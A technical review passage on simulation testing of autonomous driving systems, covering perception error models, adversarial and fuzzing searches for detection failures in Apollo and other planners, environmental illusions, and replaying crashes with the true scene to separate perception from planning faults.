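### What unavoidable crashes can still tell a tester

Discarding every unavoidable crash would waste information, because the tested car can still make a crash less severe. When the other driver pulls out 15 metres ahead, the system that reacts in 0.5 seconds hits at 8.9 m/s, and the driver that reacts more slowly hits at 13.4 m/s. The first impact has 44% of the kinetic energy of the second, which could affect whether someone survives.

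Liu and colleagues group the crashes in their traffic simulation by the speed difference at impact, in steps of 5 mph, with everything above 15 mph in the top group. Impacts at 20 and 30 mph would fall in the same group, so reporting the impact speed itself is better.

Unavoidable crashes also show how often a system gets into situations it can't escape. Liu and colleagues give the example of a tested car that stays in another driver's blind spot. When that driver changes lanes, it may be too late to brake, but the tested car could have dropped back ten seconds earlier. If one system has two such crashes per thousand miles and another has ten in the same kind of traffic, the second probably drives less defensively, even if no single crash was its fault.

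This is the best argument for counting every collision, as CARLA does. It supports using the count to compare systems that drive equally far in the same traffic, but not treating each collision as a failure of the tested car. The Driving Score also doesn't reflect whether a system made a crash less severe, because the published rules apply the same factor of 0.6 at any impact speed.

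## Which perception failures the method can and cannot reveal

A tested car that brakes too late for a swerving driver may have planned badly, or it may not have detected the driver in time. The collision costs the same number of points either way, but the developer has to repair a different part of the system. It also doesn't help much to call the crash a "perception failure", because that can mean several things:

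- *Another driver's error.* A background driver misperceives the road. The tested system perceives the scene correctly but handles the result badly.
- *An induced error.* A background driver's odd movement makes the tested system misperceive. For instance, a swerving van hides a pedestrian, or a car ends up sideways across the lane, at an angle that the detector rarely met in training.
- *An independent error.* The tested system misperceives because of weather, a faulty sensor, an unfamiliar object or a deceptive mark on the road. No other driver contributes.

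Falsifying what background drivers perceive is a direct test of how a system copes with another driver's error. Autoware's failure to yield in the Michigan traffic is a clear example, since Autoware knew the true position of every object. The method can also produce induced errors if the simulator meets certain conditions. It does not test for independent errors. Some may occur during a simulated drive, but ordinary traffic would reveal them just as well.

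### Modelling the tested system's own errors

A perception error model takes the place of the tested car's sensors and detection software, and passes a flawed list of objects to the planner. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write the car's response as

R = DP(W + E)

where W is the true world, E the perception error and DP the driving policy. This has the same form as π(f(o)), with the tested system in place of the background driver.

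The team connected such models to Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu, and ran each simulated experiment at least 30 times. In one group of tests, Apollo followed a car towards a red light while the model repeatedly dropped that car from the list. A Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "not detected", controlled the timing, so the team could set the share of time Apollo detected the car separately from the length of the gaps in detection.

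Two detectors can have the same detection rate even if one loses the car ahead for much longer at a time. Suppose each detects the car for 75% of a 12-second approach at 15 m/s, at ten frames per second. One misses every fourth frame, so it never loses the car for more than one frame at a time. The other misses the car for three seconds in a row, during which the tested car travels 45 metres.

In the experiment, collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates did not reduce them further. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. When the gaps were short, Apollo could avoid a collision even if it detected the car in only a small share of the frames.

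The team then put a pedestrian in the road. Apollo failed to keep a safe distance from a standing pedestrian whether or not the model added position errors, so the team attributed this to the driving policy. With a jaywalking pedestrian, random position errors made little difference to safety, even when their standard deviation was 12% of the distance.

Losing track of the jaywalker was far more dangerous. In this test Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame, but the model sometimes made it treat the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict the collision or brake. The team designed the test to replicate a failure behind a fatal crash in March 2018, in which an experimental automated car hit a jaywalking pedestrian in poor light.

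These error models were invented. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, learned theirs from data. They ran Apollo's perception software on recorded sensor data from nuScenes and compared its output with the dataset's labelled objects. For an object at distance r and angle θ, the resulting model first draws whether Apollo detects it. If so, it adds two errors:

- perceived distance = ε₁ · r
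- perceived angle = θ + ε₂

Both errors follow normal distributions. Their parameters and the chance of detection depend on where the object is around the car and how much of it is visible. An ε₁ of 1.4 would lengthen a distance by the same factor as in the earlier examples of a misjudged gap, but here the size of the error comes from Apollo's measured performance.

The team compared three sets of sensors in three scenarios, running each combination 500 times. The table shows how often Apollo, now in version 5.0, came within one metre of the pedestrian or the other vehicle, which the team considers as severe as a collision.

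| Scenario | Camera only | LiDAR only | Camera, LiDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian jaywalks | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slower vehicle drives ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the jaywalking scenario, Apollo detected the pedestrian about as often with the camera as with LiDAR, but its position estimates with the camera were so inaccurate that it did not recognise the coming collision. This seems to contradict the 2020 result on position errors, although the learned camera errors were presumably larger, and the two studies used different versions of Apollo.

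Piazzoni and colleagues also ran each scenario 250 times without perception errors but did not tabulate the results. The LiDAR runs are a good substitute because Apollo kept its distance in all 1,500 of them. Its planner could therefore handle these scenarios, so the camera errors must have contributed to the failures. The study leaves out phantom objects because its model only alters or removes existing objects.

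### Searching for the errors that matter

A planner may cope with a detector's usual errors and still fail when several of them coincide. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) searches for such combinations by changing only the detections that the planner receives. Hanselmann also led the earlier work on KING, which instead steers other vehicles into the tested car.

EMPERROR is a neural network that imitates a particular camera-based detector, including its phantom and duplicate objects. A vector z for each possible object determines the pattern of errors. Given the scene, each component of z has a typical value μ and a standard deviation σ. The search starts at the typical values and then repeatedly changes z in the direction that brings the planned path closer to another road user. To keep the errors plausible, it enforces the limit

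|z − μ| ≤ κσ

A larger κ permits less likely errors. The team tried this on recorded nuScenes scenes with a simple planner that had learned from human driving:

| Imitated detector | Collisions with typical errors | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | Increase at κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% | 65% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% | 85% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% | 75% |

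The 85% increase in collisions amounts to about three more per hundred scenes. The more useful result is that the errors behind successful attacks were no larger than DETR3D's ordinary errors on the same recordings. Their pattern made them dangerous, and an average error would not reveal that pattern.

The test was open-loop. The program only checked whether the planner's three-second path crossed another road user's recorded path. Some attacks made the planner brake suddenly, and a recorded vehicle behind it could not respond. The test also did not run the planner on the true scene, so the 3.36% may include collisions that the planner would have caused even with perfect perception.

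### Objects that Apollo missed

Error models contain only errors that someone has imagined or that a detector has made on recorded data. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) instead gave Apollo 7.0 simulated camera images and LiDAR data, so any mistakes were Apollo's own. They used fuzzing, which means altering a program's input at random many times and keeping the promising variants.

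The team began with ten scenes, each containing one other road user. Their program then added, removed, swapped, moved or turned road users, or changed their speed. In most test series, it kept new scenes that activated new parts of Apollo's detection networks. In one series, it kept scenes in which Apollo missed more objects. This produced 1,200 five-second rounds.

Apollo's median recall with camera and LiDAR combined was 0.6. Recall is the share of the objects present that a system detects, so in half of the rounds Apollo missed at least four objects in ten. (Pham and colleagues write six in ten, apparently by mistake.) In a typical round, Apollo detected a car in 80% of the frames but a pedestrian in only 30%.

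The team then selected rounds in which Apollo had missed or invented objects close to its path, and let them run for up to 45 seconds. Eight ended in a collision. Since the team had picked the most suspicious rounds, this is not a crash rate, but their manual analysis of the causes is informative:

- Apollo turned left into a deer that it had not detected at any point. When the team put a pedestrian of normal height in the deer's place, there was no collision.
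- In another case, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of the frames over four seconds. Reliable detection began half a second before the impact, which was too late.
- In other runs, Apollo planned a path close to a pedestrian it had not yet detected, then failed to detect the pedestrian at close range.

Some faults also involved the planner. In four cases without a collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian late, slowed down and then followed the pedestrian when it should have waited. It ended up in the wrong lane, and once on the pavement.

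HDSim could not have found the deer problem. It can make a simulated driver overlook an animal, but it does not put animals on the road that the tested car might fail to detect.

### Shadows, tyre marks and other illusions

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied marks and lighting that resemble or hide lane lines, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks. They built 94 scenes in CARLA with 14 types of illusion and tested systems including LMDrive, which had also driven among HDSim's drivers.

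LMDrive drove through eight scenes five times each, with and without the illusion, starting 5 to 10 metres before the illusion. The team counted a failure when the car deviated sideways by more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds. The failure rate was 77.5% with illusions and 11.25% without them. These rates measure deviations rather than crashes, although at least one illusion, a rail, led LMDrive into a roadside collision. They are probably not shares of runs, because 11.25% of 40 runs would be 4.5. In the team's test of OpenPilot, a driver assistance system, road damage produced the same kind of deviation in 92.31% of frames.

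Of the six systems, LMDrive lost the smallest share of its score among HDSim's aggressive drivers. The illusions exposed a weakness in LMDrive that no change to other drivers' perception would have targeted, so the HDSim result alone might have made it seem the most robust. The two measures are not comparable, however.

The team repeated the test with small robots on a model road. A robot steered by a lane-detection network called LaneATT completed 32 of 40 trials without a collision when there were no illusions, but only 9 with them. For a robot controlled by vision-language models, the number fell from 23 to 4. A smaller version of LaneATT had lost only about five percentage points of accuracy on the benchmark's images, so a modest drop in a perception score can accompany a much larger drop in driving performance. However, the LaneATT robot depended entirely on the detected centre of its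 lane, while a real car would usually have other information to use.

### Misperceptions that other drivers induce

The method can induce a perception error in the tested system only if that system's perception depends on where the other vehicles are. In the Michigan simulation, if a van swerved in front of a pedestrian, the pedestrian would still be on Autoware's list of objects. The exact maps that KING gave its planner have the same limitation.

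AdvSim, an earlier method, directly changes other vehicles' trajectories to create dangerous situations and regenerates the LiDAR data to match. The tested system must detect the vehicles in the altered scene, so a collision can result from a missed or misplaced object. Regenerating the sensor data would work equally well when trajectories change because simulated drivers misperceive their surroundings. CARLA also produces sensor data as the traffic moves, so HDSim may already have caused some perception errors in the systems it tested. HDSim's three published crash descriptions do not separate what the tested car detected from how it responded.

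A test does not always need simulated sensor data. Kahn and colleagues traced lines of sight to find which vehicles were hidden, and an error model can use the same geometry. In the 2023 model by Piazzoni and colleagues, an object is less likely to be detected when another vehicle covers part of it. The model does not include the angle from which the sensor views a vehicle, so it could not show that a detector fails on a car standing sideways. A test with simulated sensors might show this, provided that the failure is not caused by unrealistic images or LiDAR points.

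A vehicle that blocks the view does not always make the situation more dangerous. In the scenario with both a jaywalker and a slower vehicle, the vehicle could hide the jaywalker, but the camera-only car came within a metre of an obstacle in 59.0% of runs, compared with 99.2% when the jaywalker was alone. The team attributes this to the car driving more slowly with two potential obstacles ahead. Similarly, a swerving van could hide a pedestrian but also make the tested car slow down enough to avoid a collision.

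### Replaying a crash with the true scene

To find out whether perception contributed to a crash, a tester can rewind the scene and repeat it, as with a reference driver. This time the tested system stays in control of its car, but its planner receives the true object data in the perception module's usual format. The tester should run the scene several times this way and several times with the system's own perception.

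If the crash disappears when the driving system is given the true scene, perception contributed to it but may not be the only cause, since a more cautious planner might have coped with the same error. If the crash remains, the tester should look at prediction and planning, or use a reference driver to check whether it was avoidable.

Repeating the runs reduces the risk of mistaking coincidence for an effect of perception. If the tested car crashes in 18 of 20 runs with its own perception and in 2 of 20 with the true scene, perception clearly matters. If the numbers are 11 and 9, the original crash may have depended on a small difference in timing, and a single replay could have suggested either that perception mattered or that it didn't.

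A tester also has to decide what belongs in the true scene. If it includes a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the planner receives the position of someone no sensor could have detected. The crash will probably disappear, and the tester may wrongly blame the detector, so it is better to start with only the objects that were visible from the car. If the crash disappears only after the tester adds the hidden pedestrian, the remedy is to drive more slowly past the van.

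The 2020 study by Piazzoni and colleagues includes a comparison of this kind. Apollo had trouble with the standing pedestrian even when it received the exact position, so the team looked for the fault in the driving policy. The deer in the Apollo fuzzing study provides weaker evidence, because replacing it with a pedestrian changed both the object and whether Apollo detected it, and Apollo may treat pedestrians more cautiously. A stricter test would leave the deer in place and add it to the planner's list, though the tester might have to choose a label for it if the planner has no category for animals.

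### Combining both changes

A replay explains one crash. To compare the causes over many drives, a tester can run the same system under four conditions. The crash counts below are invented:

| Crashes per 1,000 drives | System's own perception | True scene |
|---|---|---|
| Other drivers perceive accurately | 10 | 4 |
| Other drivers misperceive | 100 | 40 |

When the system is given the true scene, misperceiving drivers add 36 crashes. In these crashes, the system either responded badly to another driver's error or could not have avoided the collision. Misperceiving drivers add 90 crashes when the system relies on its own perception. The other 54 come from the combination of these drivers and the system's own perception errors.

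Many of the 54 may not be induced errors, because the system might lose track of nearby cars for a second at a time in any traffic. This does no harm behind a steady driver, but it may cause a crash if someone cuts in during that second. The tester can check by comparing how often the system misses or misplaces nearby vehicles in the two conditions where it uses its own perception. If this happens much more often among misperceiving drivers, their movements are probably inducing errors.

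Published studies have tested parts of this design. HDSim covers the left column, with six systems in normal and misperceiving traffic. InterFuser scored 100 in normal traffic with its own perception, so giving it the true scene could not have raised its score. The important test still missing for InterFuser is to give it the true scene in misperceiving traffic. Liu and colleagues tested that condition with Autoware, which had a high crash rate. This shows that a system can do badly among inattentive drivers without misperceiving anything.

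*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs each simulated traffic scenario twice, first with the tested car's true state and then with errors in its lane position, estimated speed and information about nearby traffic. The "agents" in the title are software components that divide up the testing. One uses a language model to write each scenario, including a condition such as fog or night. Another compares the two runs, and a third uses the results to choose which scenarios to vary next.

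The team ran 50 iterations of each configuration in two environments:

| Failures per 100 scenarios | Coordinated components | Same components without coordination | Scenario writer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 52 | 14 | 12 |
| Roundabout | 52 | 58 | 38 |

Coordination helped greatly on the highway but not at the roundabout. The results measure how well each configuration finds failures, so they are weak evidence of how safely any real system drives. The tested car followed a simple fixed set of rules. The simulator, HighwayEnv, has no perception stack, and Gu and colleagues describe their injected errors as a "proxy" for degraded perception. The "fog" preset therefore changes numbers in the car's state and does not test whether a camera can detect a car in fog. The surrounding traffic followed ordinary rules in both runs, so the study does not show how the tested car's errors would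 combine with those of other drivers.

### Why end-to-end systems are harder to diagnose

The replay works only if the tester can replace the system's perception with the true scene. This is possible in a modular system because its planner reads a list of objects. An end-to-end system may instead pass thousands of learned numbers between parts of its network, and nobody knows which numbers would represent the true scene. EMPERROR is also hard to apply to end-to-end systems because it produces bounding boxes. Hanselmann and colleagues leave an extension to learned features for future work.

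If an end-to-end system has an internal map or list of objects, a tester could correct it. But the planner may also receive information by other routes, and a missed car could still be missing from that information. The planner was also trained on the network's own imperfect output, so it may respond strangely to a perfect version.

The tester can instead make the scene easier to perceive. Zhang and colleagues did this when they ran LMDrive through pairs of scenes with and without an illusion, which required no knowledge of the network's internal representation. The comparison shows whether the illusion contributed to a failure, but not whether LMDrive misjudged the lane or judged it correctly and then steered badly. Removing one shadow also leaves every other perception error in place, so this test is narrower than replacing perception altogether.

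### Whether a background driver can stand in for the tested system

Because π(f(o)) and DP(W + E) have the same form, HDSim might seem to test perception errors without extra work. If Roach, HDSim's background driver, drives into another car because the distance on its map is wrong, the tested system might do the same after a similar error of its own.

This inference is unreliable even when the driving policy stays the same. Apollo's planner handled every scenario with the learned LiDAR errors but failed in most runs with the camera errors. The effect of an error also depends on the situation. When Apollo followed a car, frequent short lapses in detection were easier to handle than rare long ones, but frequent tracking errors were dangerous when a pedestrian was about to cross its path.

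There is less reason to expect the same response from a different policy. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that one policy may tolerate phantom objects but react badly to wrong labels, while another does the opposite. Roach also trained only on exact maps, whereas the planner in the EMPERROR study trained on the output of its own detector and could learn to allow for that detector's usual errors. A tested system may slow down when its detections become uncertain, but Roach receives no sign that its map is wrong.

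The errors also differ in kind. HDSim uses a language model to select errors that a tired or aggressive person might make, such as consistently overestimating distances. A camera-based detector may report the same car twice at different distances, or lose a pedestrian for half a second. HDSim's misperceiving drivers could still complete their routes in normal traffic, which is some evidence that Roach tolerates human-like errors, but it does not show whether InterFuser tolerates detector errors.

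The inference would be sound if the tested system used the same policy with the same input format and safeguards, and if f produced the errors that system's detector makes in similar situations. A tester who can meet these conditions already has a perception error model and can apply it to the tested system directly.
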